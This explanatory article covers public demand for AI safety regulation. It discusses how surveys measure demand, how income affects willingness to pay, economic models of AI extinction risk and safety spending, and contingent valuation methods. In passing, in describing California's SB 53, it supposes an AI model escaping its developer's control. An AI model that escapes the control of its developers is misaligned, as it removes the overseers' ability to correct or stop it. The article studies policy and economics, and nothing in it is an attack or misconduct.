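# How public demand for AI safety regulation varies with income and across countries

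## What demand for AI safety regulation means

Public demand for AI safety regulation is how much people want laws that make artificial intelligence safer, and what they would give up to get them. Researchers study it mainly through opinion surveys. One question is whether people in richer countries, such as Sweden, want these laws more than people in poorer ones, such as Kenya, and whether richer people within a country want them more than poorer people do. The answers matter to governments unsure whether voters will accept a costly rule, and to anyone who hopes that countries with very different incomes will agree on common rules.

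The level of public demand for AI safety regulation depends on what counts as demand. About 8 in 10 US adults told the Associated Press-NORC Center, a polling partnership, that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But in the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), only 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, and AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the pollsters asked different groups different questions. The same person could easily give both answers, and neither pollster asked how much respondents would pay for regulation.

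### What the rules cover

AI safety regulation means binding public rules intended to prevent harm from AI. This excludes a company's voluntary promises, which aren't binding, and subsidies for AI research, which bind nobody and have another purpose. The definition is still broad, as three laws now in force illustrate.

California's SB 53 regulates "frontier" AI models, those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA archive). The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and if it arises in one of a few ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its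 developer's control. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. California requires no licence and lets each company set its own thresholds for danger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while public bodies check their claims, and notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

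A second Californian law, SB 243, covers only companion chatbots, which are AI programs that people talk to for company. Operators must disclose that the companion is an AI, keep protocols to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and give minors special protection, according to the legal publisher Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that both Californian laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

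The European Union has gone further and banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers both sale and use. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

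These laws differ in whom they protect, what they cost and who pays. A respondent who says yes to "regulating AI" may have in mind any of these laws, a licensing system much stricter than SB 53, or a measure that is not a safety rule, such as a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

### Four things that pass for demand

Reports on public opinion often conflate four things that surveys measure with different questions: worry about AI, agreement that AI needs rules, the priority people give those rules over other goals, and willingness to pay for them.

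Worry is the easiest to ask about. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. This doesn't measure support for regulation, because someone can be very concerned and still think that no law would help, or be concerned about something that safety rules don't cover. For example, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke about the AP-NORC poll said his main worry was that people, including him, would lose their jobs. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's ban addresses job losses.

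Agreement that AI needs rules is closer to demand for regulation than worry about AI is. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in seven countries to what extent they "agree or disagree that AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. They asked separately whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, so their survey distinguishes worry from agreement. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and the question doesn't specify what the rules would contain, who would write them or what would be sacrificed for them.

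To measure priority, a survey has to make respondents choose between goals. Lundgren and Tallberg showed respondents pairs of invented proposals and had them choose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation in AI. Not all AI regulation is safety regulation, since a rule can be meant to speed AI up. Pew's question about voting measures how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, a different sort of priority that political scientists call salience. A voter may strongly prefer safety to innovation in AI policy but not consider AI when deciding how to vote.

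AP-NORC's question about human control is a weak measure of priority because respondents could call as many goals important as they liked. Most of them also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important.

Willingness to pay is the most money or income a person would give up to get something, such as a lower risk. Safety rules might raise taxes, but they can also make AI services more expensive, delay useful products, or slow wage growth. Lundgren and Tallberg attached no price to their proposals, so a respondent who chose safety over innovation may have been willing to give up a lot for it, or nothing.

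A person can be concerned about AI and still be unwilling to pay anything for safety regulation. Teresa, a hypothetical office cleaner, takes home $900 a month and spends $890 of it on rent, food, bus fares and her mother's medicine. She is much more concerned than excited about AI, gives 7 out of 7 to the statement that it requires regulation, and always picks a proposal for safety over one for innovation. But when an interviewer asks whether she would still want a new safety law if it added $5 a month to her phone bill, she says no. Her willingness to pay is zero, since she also refuses $1 a month because the $10 she has left is all she has for emergencies.

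Teresa's answers are consistent, because willingness to pay depends on how much money someone has as well as how much they want something. If her pay rose to $1,500, she might well agree to pay the $5 without changing any of her opinions about AI. Income therefore directly affects willingness to pay, but it is linked to worry or agreement only through other factors, such as how much people hear about AI or what they stand to lose from it.

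Other people are willing to pay nothing for different reasons. A well-paid engineer may refuse to pay the $5 because she thinks AI companies should bear the cost, or because she expects the government to botch the law. People can also pay for protection against a risk they don't worry much about, as many do when they buy a smoke alarm.

### Stated and revealed preferences, and goods that everyone shares

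Everything Teresa told the interviewer is a stated preference, which researchers infer from answers to survey questions, including hypothetical choices. They infer a revealed preference from what people do when choosing means giving something up. Suppose a company asks 100 users of its chatbot whether they would pay $2 more a month for a version that outside experts have tested. If 60 say yes but 20 buy it when it goes on sale, the stated preference is 60% and the revealed preference is 20%.

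It is tempting to treat the 20 as the truth and the 60 as talk, and for a pair of shoes that would be roughly fair. For safety it is less clear, because much of what AI safety regulation provides is a public good: something that protects or benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Take a town of 1,000 people in which each resident would pay up to $5 for a protection that costs $2,000 in all. Together they value it at $5,000, so it is well worth having. But no resident will spend $2,000 to get $5 worth of safety, and each does best if the others pay. A tax of $2 a head solves the problem and leaves everyone $3 better off. So a resident who gives nothing to a voluntary collection and then votes for the tax is perfectly consistent, and a researcher who looked only at the collection would conclude, wrongly, that she doesn't care. (Economists add up sums in the same way to get the value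 of a statistical life, the money people together would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided.)

AI safety rules differ in how widely their benefits are shared. If SB 53 helps to prevent an AI-run cyberattack on the power grid, everyone keeps their electricity, including people who opposed the law. A worried parent can get some of the protection in the companion chatbot law privately, by choosing a stricter app for their child. What people buy for themselves is therefore better evidence of demand for chatbot safeguards than of demand for protection that everyone shares.

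### How demand can grow with income

"Richer people want it more" can mean two different things, and economists separate them with the income elasticity: the percentage change in demand or willingness to pay that goes with a 1% higher income. For modest changes one can work it out by division:

income elasticity = % change in willingness to pay ÷ % change in income

Suppose a household earning $40,000 a year would pay $100 a year for safer AI, and a similar household earns 10% more, or $44,000. If the second household would pay 5% more, or $105, the income elasticity is 0.5. It would pay more dollars but a slightly smaller share of its income (0.24% instead of 0.25%). If it would pay 20% more, or $120, the elasticity is 2 and the share rises to 0.27%. A good with an income elasticity above 1 is called a luxury good, which means only that richer people spend a larger share of their income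 on it, not that it is frivolous.

So demand can rise with income even when safety is far from a luxury. A survey that counts how many people agree with a statement can't show whether safety is a luxury, because agreement can't exceed 100%. If 80% of poor respondents agree that AI needs rules, agreement among the rich can be at most a quarter higher, even if they earn ten times as much. Willingness to pay, measured in money, has no such ceiling, but Teresa's is zero, and a percentage change can't be calculated from zero.

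### Three comparisons

A claim that demand varies with income may rest on a comparison between countries, between people in one country, or over time.

Comparisons between countries use national averages. The Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones, using the World Bank's classification by national income per person. Each group spans a wide range of incomes. The high-income group includes Chile and Poland as well as the United States, and the middle-income group includes Bangladesh and Kenya as well as Turkey. The comparison leaves out the World Bank's low-income group, which contains the world's poorest countries.

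Comparisons between people compare richer and poorer residents of the same country. This takes some care in a survey of several countries, because the richest respondents will mostly live in the richest countries. When Lundgren and Tallberg estimate how support for regulation varies with personal income, they include country fixed effects, which remove each country's average. In effect, they compare Indians with Indians and Germans with Germans.

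Few surveys allow comparisons over time, which require asking the same population the same question at least twice. Lundgren and Tallberg ran their survey once, in December 2025. The Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) covers 37 countries, but the question about jobs had been asked before only in the United States, two years earlier. That survey is unusual in allowing all three comparisons, but it measures worry about jobs rather than demand for regulation. A change in responses over two years is also weak evidence about the effect of income, because AI changes far more in that time than most people's pay does.

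The three comparisons can differ even in direction. The invented table below shows two countries, each divided into a poorer and a richer half. The last column gives the share of people in each half who want strict AI safety rules.

| Country | Group | Average income | Want strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | Poorer half | $4,000 | 50% |
| Poorer country | Richer half | $12,000 | 40% |
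| Poorer country | Everyone | $8,000 | 45% |
| Richer country | Poorer half | $30,000 | 80% |
| Richer country | Richer half | $70,000 | 70% |
| Richer country | Everyone | $50,000 | 75% |

Demand for AI safety regulation is higher in the richer country (75%) than in the poorer one (45%), but within each country it is 10 points lower among people with higher incomes. These patterns are compatible because they may have different causes. Perhaps everyone in the richer country encounters AI at work and reads about its failures, which raises demand at every income level. Perhaps better-off people in both countries own shares in technology companies or find AI more useful, which lowers their demand a little.

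The two "Everyone" rows don't show whether rich people want strict rules more than poor people do. Inferring a relationship between individuals from group averages is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. It is also a mistake to infer differences between countries from a relationship within one. A pollster who surveyed only the poorer country and found that poor people there favor strict rules more would be wrong to expect support to be highest in the poorest country. Even when the two relationships run in the same direction, they may differ in strength. Averaging hides most of the differences between individuals, so a relationship that is strong across countries can be weak across people.

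The table also doesn't show how demand will change as the poorer country grows. If its average income rises to $50,000, demand might reach 75%, provided that growth also brings whatever raises demand in the richer country, such as wide exposure to AI. If the difference comes from something growth doesn't change, such as a long habit of trusting regulators, demand could stay near 45%. If the pattern within each country carries over to the country as a whole, so that people want less regulation as they get richer, demand could fall.

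## Why richer societies might pay more for safety

Economists expect richer people to pay more for a lower risk of death because they have more money and each dollar matters less to them. Some also argue that richer people would give up a larger share of their income, which would make safety a luxury good. Both claims are about willingness to pay, so they don't predict who worries about AI or who agrees that it needs rules. They apply to AI safety regulation only if people expect the rules to save lives.

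### Another dollar or another year

A life can get better through more consumption each year or through more years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares the two with a standard formula for the well-being that a person gets from one year of life:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is the person's consumption that year, γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the constant ū sets how good it is to be alive, with death counted as zero. If γ is above 1, well-being approaches ū as consumption grows but never exceeds it.

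With γ = 2, ū = 5 and consumption scaled so that c = 1 is the average in a rich country, the formula reduces to 5 − 1/c. A year of life at c = 1 is worth 4 units of well-being. Doubling consumption raises that to 4.5, and doubling it again raises it only to 4.75. Someone at c = 1 with 40 years left would gain 20 units from a permanent doubling, as much as from living five more years at c = 1. Even unlimited consumption would add only 40 units, the equivalent of ten more years.

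To put a price on a year of life, divide u(c) by u′(c), the well-being that a little more consumption adds (here 1/c²):

value of a life-year = u(c) ÷ u′(c)

At c = 1 this is 4 ÷ 1, so a life-year is worth four years' consumption. For someone who consumes a quarter as much, a year of life brings 1 unit of well-being (5 − 4), and a little extra consumption matters 16 times as much as it does to the richer person. Her life-year is therefore worth 1 ÷ 16, or 0.0625, which is a quarter of her own yearly consumption. She may want to live just as much, but any money she spends on safety leaves her less for food and rent.

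Here, a fourfold difference in consumption produces a 64-fold difference in the value of a life-year. Over a gap this large, the average income elasticity is the exponent that turns the income ratio into the ratio of values. If people consume what they earn, that exponent is 3, because 4³ = 64.

Measured income elasticities are much lower than the example's. Economists usually study how much people pay or accept for small changes in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, their value of a statistical life is $10 million. Many estimates come from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, so they measure revealed preferences. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, pooled estimates of this kind and found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and slightly above 1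 in other countries. The example's elasticity is more than four times the U.S. figure and about three times the figure for other countries.

Choosing a different ū wouldn't close the gap, because the elasticity in this formula equals γ + 1/v, where v is the value of a life-year divided by the person's annual consumption. With γ = 2, the elasticity is above 2 at every income. An elasticity of 1 requires a γ below 1, but well-being then has no upper limit as consumption rises, and the case for safety as a luxury mostly disappears.

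The formula also fails for very poor people. It gives a year of life zero value at c = 0.2 and negative value below that, which would make being alive worse than being dead. Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, where c would be roughly 0.02. People there plainly want to live, so the formula is wrong for them. Economists fit its constants to rich countries.

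Richer people pay more to avoid a given risk of death, but it is much less clear whether they pay a larger share of their income, especially within a rich country.

### From hospitals to dangerous technology

Economists first applied the argument to medicine. Over half a century, Americans had spent a rising share of their resources on health and lived longer. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) asked whether this was a rational response to higher incomes. In their model it is, because as people grow richer, additional consumption of other goods adds less to their well-being and life becomes more valuable, so they will pay more to extend it. Health spending therefore grows faster than income, with an income elasticity well above 1. In the working-paper version, Hall and Jones projected that health spending would reach 33% of the economy by the middle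 of this century.

The model's elasticity follows from assumptions about preferences, mainly that extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer. It also depends on extra health spending continuing to extend life. Health care also mostly benefits the patient, whereas much of AI safety is a public good.

Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) extended the idea to technology in general. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) summarises it as a model in which inventors choose between ordinary technologies and ones that make people safer. As society gets richer, it shifts towards safety and accepts slower growth in return for better odds of survival. The shift is larger if the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer.

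Rich countries show signs of a shift toward safety. Clancy lists health's growing share of both research and total spending, a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations, and the growth of research on alternative energy. These trends are only correlated with rising income. Rich countries' populations also aged over those decades, for example, and older people would need more health care at any income.

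In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones considers a technology that might make everyone rich or kill everyone. Suppose each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as v, the value of a life-year measured in years of consumption, is below 10% ÷ 1% = 10. In the United States v is about 6, because a $10 million value of a statistical life spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year, and annual consumption is around $40,000 per person. v rises as people get richer, and when it reaches 10, society should stop running the AI.

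How soon a society reaches the cut-off depends on γ. If γ = 1, the formula becomes ū + log c and v rises very slowly. Society should then run AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cut-off falls to 5. For Americans v is already 6, so they shouldn't start running AI.

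Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, so none of these figures is a forecast. The model also treats humanity as one decision-maker with one level of income. The link between income and caution doesn't depend on the specific numbers, as long as γ is 1 or more. Richer people then need a larger benefit to accept the same risk of death. The exception is an AI that also cures diseases, because extra years of life don't lose their value as people get rich. A wealthy society might accept a large risk to get them.

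### Risk that rises before it falls

A society can also spend money to make a dangerous technology safer. In the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, it decides continuously how much consumption to give up for this purpose. The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss, is

risk = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and x is the share of it that they do consume. The remainder, 1 − x, goes to safety. It might pay for monitoring new diseases, or it might be income lost because the government has banned a risky process.

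The model depends mainly on three assumptions about α and β. First, α is above zero, so better technology is more dangerous if nothing else changes. Second, β is larger than α, so a society could lower the risk by freezing its consumption and putting all further growth into safety. Without this assumption, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to nothing. Third, β is above 1, so each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before.

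In this model, a poor society spends nothing on safety because extra consumption is valuable and the future isn't yet worth much, so risk rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future is worth more, so they begin to give up consumption for safety, and the risk eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who write that "safety is a luxury," call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea in environmental economics that pollution first rises and then falls as a country grows richer.

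In their illustrative simulation, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2% a year, and the risk today is about 0.1% a year. The risk rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Putting the simulation's values into their long-run formulas gives consumption growth of only 0.8% a year, compared with the 2% that technology would allow, while the yearly risk shrinks by 0.4% a year. People give up a growing share of their potential income to safety, and the share they consume eventually falls towards zero, even though they keep getting richer.

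Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the yearly risk falls in inverse proportion to the number of years elapsed, but the sum of these risks still grows without limit, so catastrophe eventually happens. If γ is below 1, extra consumption stays so attractive that the yearly risk settles at a constant level above zero.

The low measured elasticities are a problem for this argument. The value of a life-year in this model also has an elasticity of γ + 1/v, so an elasticity of 1 would put γ below 1, the range in which humanity doesn't survive. This conflicts with the macroeconomic research, based on other kinds of behaviour, from which Trammell and Aschenbrenner took their central estimate of 1.5 for γ. People's choices about small everyday risks may be a poor guide to how they value survival at much higher incomes, but it is inconsistent to use those choices to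 set the value of life while ignoring what they imply about γ.

The model also assumes a planner who weighs consumption against safety for everyone and carries out the best policy. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high, partly because wealth raises the planner's willingness to pay for safety. But real AI developers compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models rival companies and finds that more resources for each company always bring advanced AI sooner, but could either raise or lower the risk of doom. People in a rich society whose companies are racing may therefore want more safety than they get.

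### How much spending would be justified

If we put a value on a life, we can calculate how much a society should spend to avoid a danger of known size. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US government agencies use to assess safety policies. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

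The sum is easier to justify because it buys protection for all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

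The best level of spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In the central case of Jones's model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. People care only about their own lives, and γ is 2. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes.

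| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (central case) | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Extinction risk 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| Value of life $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| People also value one future generation of equal size | 29.5 |

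The best amount to spend falls to 7.2% if the spending is less effective, because there is less reason to spend, and to 12.5% if it is more effective, because less money is needed.

Multiplying a risk by the value of life overstates how much to spend on safety when the amounts are this large. The paper's quick approximation gives 40% of GDP for the central case. The full calculation gives less than half that, because each extra dollar is harder to give up than the last and buys less safety.

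Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in a third of them, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. The best amount is also zero if the extinction risk is 0.1% and everything else is as in the central case.

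*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also finds that a planner acting for humanity would pay heavily to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk couldn't be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to build AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. If well-being has no upper limit, the planner might prefer to build it, because the gains could outweigh the risk of extinction, but would still pay a great deal for safety.

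The effectiveness of safety spending is the least certain input to these calculations. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. The 15.8% figure is therefore calculated correctly, but its main input is a guess. The guess matters less for a much smaller commitment, and in a later presentation Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion.

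None of this is evidence of public demand. The calculation shows what a government should spend if AI is as dangerous as assumed, if money helps as much as assumed, and if people value protection from AI as they value protection from dangerous jobs. A voter may reject all three assumptions. Actual spending has been far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that about $100 million was spent in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds. They think this figure is far below the true total because it omits income lost to regulation and work done mainly for other reasons. Even so, it is a thousandth of the smallest sum that Jones recommends for AI alone. Such low spending could mean that people want much less safety than the model justifies, or that they want that much but have no way of getting it.

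### From a rich country to a poorer one

Analysts who lack a value of life for a poorer country often transfer one from a richer country and adjust it for income:

value in poorer country = value in richer country × (income ratio)^elasticity

Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American. In a country with a tenth of American income, about $8,500 a person, it would be worth $10,000 if the income elasticity is 1, the same share of income as in America. If the elasticity is 1.5, it would be worth about $3,200, and the share would be more than two-thirds smaller.

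The next table adds a country with a quarter of American income. It also adds two versions of the well-being formula, the one worked through above and one with γ = 1 in which a year of life in America is worth 6 years' consumption.

| Method of transfer | A quarter of US income | A tenth of US income |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 1 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Elasticity 1.5 | $12,500 | $3,200 |
| Formula with γ = 1 | $19,200 | $6,200 |
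| Formula with γ = 2, ū = 5 | $1,600 | below zero |

The version with γ = 1 gives sensible results for both countries, with an elasticity of around 1.2, but it also has society accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. The version with γ = 2 implies much more caution about AI but gives nonsensical results for the poorer country. So the formula that best fits the differences between countries does not provide the strongest case for safety.

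Using an elasticity estimated within the United States would be a mistake here, because an elasticity of 0.6, the middle of Viscusi and Masterman's American range, would imply that people in the country with a tenth of the income value the same protection at about $25,000, nearly three times what they earn in a year.

The choice of elasticity also changes how much spending a poorer society could justify. At an elasticity of 1.5, a life in a society with a tenth of American income is worth about a third as many years of consumption as an American one. That change alone lowers the best level of spending in the central case of Jones's model from 15.8% of GDP to about 3%. At an elasticity of 1, it stays at 15.8%. Both figures assume that a given share of GDP buys the same proportional cut in risk everywhere. This assumption favors small economies, since 3% of their GDP pays for far fewer researchers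 and inspectors than 3% of America's.

### Why poorer countries might pay less, or want less

People with lower incomes can pay less for safety, and they may also find a risky technology more attractive. Jones argues that people in the poorest countries, and poorer people in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

Under his formula, the disagreement could be sharp. Suppose again that AI brings 10% growth with a 2% yearly risk of extinction, and that γ is 2. Americans shouldn't start running AI. But in a country with half their consumption, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption, well below the cut-off of 5. People there should want AI to run for more than five years, at a cumulative risk of about 10%. The two populations have the same preferences and beliefs about the danger, and differ only in how much they already consume.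 Since extinction would kill both, they can't both get the policy they want.

The prospect of better medicine could also make poorer societies more willing to accept the risks of AI. Jones estimates that even a very cautious society (γ = 3) would accept a 25% chance of extinction if AI halved death rates. Where many people die young of treatable diseases, lower death rates may be AI's most appealing benefit. But a country that expects foreign AI companies to keep most of the gains has less reason to accept the risk.

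Poorer countries also face more urgent dangers. These reduce the value of AI safety partly because someone who may die of something else first gets less from protection against a future AI catastrophe. This part of the effect is fairly small. A person with a 2% yearly chance of dying from other causes has an 82% chance of being alive in ten years, compared with 98% for someone with a 0.2% yearly chance, so protection against a catastrophe ten years from now is worth about a sixth less to the first person.

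Competition for money probably matters more. If a health ministry can still prevent a death for every $5,000 it spends on vaccines, an AI safety programme costing $10 million would have to prevent more than 2,000 expected deaths to be a better use of the money. In a country that has already bought the cheap protection and now spends $5 million to prevent a death, the same programme would have to prevent more than two. Officials in the first country can take the AI risk just as seriously and still be right to buy the vaccines. Politics also matters. In a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh observes that even altruistic policymakers face strong pressure to concentrate on immediate, local and visible problems.

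Finally, poorer countries can leave the work to richer ones. Leigh describes human survival as a global public good, which gives each country a reason to hope that others will pay. This incentive is strongest for small economies. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and is worth $50 billion to the world, of which one small country gets 1%, or $500 million. The country would lose money by running the programme alone, but if the United States ran it, the country would get the same benefit without paying. It would also gain from joining an agreement that charged it 1% of the cost, or $10 million. A government that spends nothing on AI safety at home may therefore be sincere when it calls for international rules.

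Countries find it harder to free-ride on each other's safety efforts when the danger is local. American research on keeping powerful models under control could protect Kenyans as well as Americans, but a Californian law on companion chatbots gives a Kenyan teenager no rights against the company that runs one. Kenya has to pass its own law to guarantee that protection.

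## How surveys measure demand and willingness to pay

People can't buy AI safety regulation, so researchers have to ask them what they would give up for it. The form of the question limits what researchers can learn.

### Agreeing and disagreeing

In an agree-disagree item, people say how much they agree with a statement such as "AI requires regulation". The result is the share who agree, or an average score, and it doesn't measure how highly people prioritize regulation or how much they would pay for it.

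Questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement can mismeasure opinion, because some people agree with almost anything. According to *Instrument Bias*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, studies consistently find this habit more often among people of low socioeconomic status and in collectivist cultures. It could therefore make poorer people look more supportive of regulation than they are.

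Surveys can correct for people who agree with any statement by giving half the sample the opposite one, such as "AI should be left unregulated". Suppose that in one country 72% agree that AI requires regulation and 48% agree that it should be left unregulated. The shares add up to 120%, so if everyone else answers sincerely, 20% of people agree with whichever statement they read. Subtracting them from the 72% leaves 52% who favor regulation, which is 65% of the sincere respondents. In a second country the shares are 70% and 30%, so by the same reasoning nobody agrees automatically and support is 70%, higher than in the first country even though fewer people agreed with the original statement.

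The correction assumes that nobody habitually disagrees. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) tested statistical corrections and scales that mix statements worded in opposite directions, and found that estimated relationships between attitudes depended on which remedy the analyst chose. It is probably better to avoid agree-disagree questions and ask whether government should do more about AI, less, or about the same as now.

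### Choosing between goals

Surveys can keep people from agreeing with everything by making them choose. The World Values Survey, an international poll, has asked people whether freedom or security matters more. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) reports that freedom came first in only five of more than sixty countries. The answers show which goal people put first, but not how much freedom they would give up for a given amount of security.

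A ranking can also hide that someone wants none of the options. In *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of Americans to rank four ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions from power plants. About half put emissions standards first, but fewer than 40% supported standards when asked about each policy separately. People who oppose all four policies still have to rank one first. Surveys can avoid this problem by offering "leave things as they are" as a choice.

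### Voting on a policy with a price

In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a policy, say what it would cost the household, and ask whether the respondent would pay. The method became famous and controversial after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when a US government agency convened an expert panel to judge whether such surveys could put a value on damage to nature.

A survey about a licensing law for powerful AI models might read: "Developers can now release these models without outside testing. Over the next ten years, the average person has a 4-in-100,000 chance of dying in an AI accident. A new agency with the power to block unsafe models would halve that risk. Every household would pay $20 a month for ten years through higher phone and internet bills. The law will pass if a majority votes for it. Would you vote for or against it?"

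*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) recommends that surveys tell respondents what the present situation is, what would change and how. Respondents also need to know who would pay, how often, for how long and by what means, and whether they can refuse.

Researchers vary the cost at random, so that each respondent sees one amount. Here are some invented results.

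| Monthly cost | Would vote for the law |
|---|---|
| $5 | 70% |
| $10 | 60% |
| $20 | 50% |
| $40 | 20% |

Half of the households would pay at least $20, so the median willingness to pay is $20. The average is harder to find because nobody stated their maximum. A cautious analyst counts 20% of households at $40, 30% at $20, 10% at $10, 10% at $5 and the rest at zero, which gives an average of at least $15.50. The median shows the price at which the law would lose a referendum. The average multiplied by the number of households can be compared with the law's total cost.

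These values are for the whole package, so they don't show whether people valued the testing or the power to block a model. They also don't apply to a law on companion chatbots.

Johnston and colleagues note that open questions, which ask people for the most they would pay, produce many zeros and many unrealistically high sums. Someone who expects the government to set the price anyway can say $500 to help the law pass, or $0 to keep the price down. A single yes-no vote on a stated price leaves less room for such tactics. A person who would pay up to $12 does best to vote yes at $10 and no at $20, if the payment is compulsory and the vote might affect the outcome.

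Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, ran a field experiment with choices that ranged from being financially binding to having no direct financial consequence. Their results suggest that people can answer truthfully if they think their choice has more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Researchers can therefore tell respondents which officials will see the results, and ask afterwards whether they believed it. Even then, some hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay, may remain.

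A single vote reveals little about the most each person would pay, so some researchers add a follow-up bid. Someone who accepts $20 is then asked about $40, and someone who refuses is asked about $10. A yes followed by a no places the person's maximum between $20 and $40. The follow-up makes the estimate more precise, but a second price can make the first look negotiable, which weakens the reason to answer truthfully. If the follow-up comes as a surprise, the first answer is unaffected. The safest approach is to analyze the first answers alone and then check whether the follow-ups change the result.

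### When the answers don't mean what they seem to

People may offer to pay about the same amount to avoid a risk, whatever its size. Suppose people in one group would pay $10 each to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, which makes the value of a statistical life $1 million. If people in a second group would also pay $10 each to avoid a 1-in-a-million chance, the value is $10 million, so the researcher's choice of risk determines the result. Johnston and colleagues consider it largely established that stated values can respond to the size of the benefit, but economists still disagree about whether they respond enough.

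The standard check is to describe different risks to different groups and see whether willingness to pay rises with the benefit. Grids of dots and risk ladders, which place an unfamiliar risk beside familiar ones, help people understand small numbers. In surveys about AI, respondents may also ignore the stated risk and use their own estimate. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone isn't valuing a cut from 4 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Researchers should therefore ask respondents what risk they had in mind.

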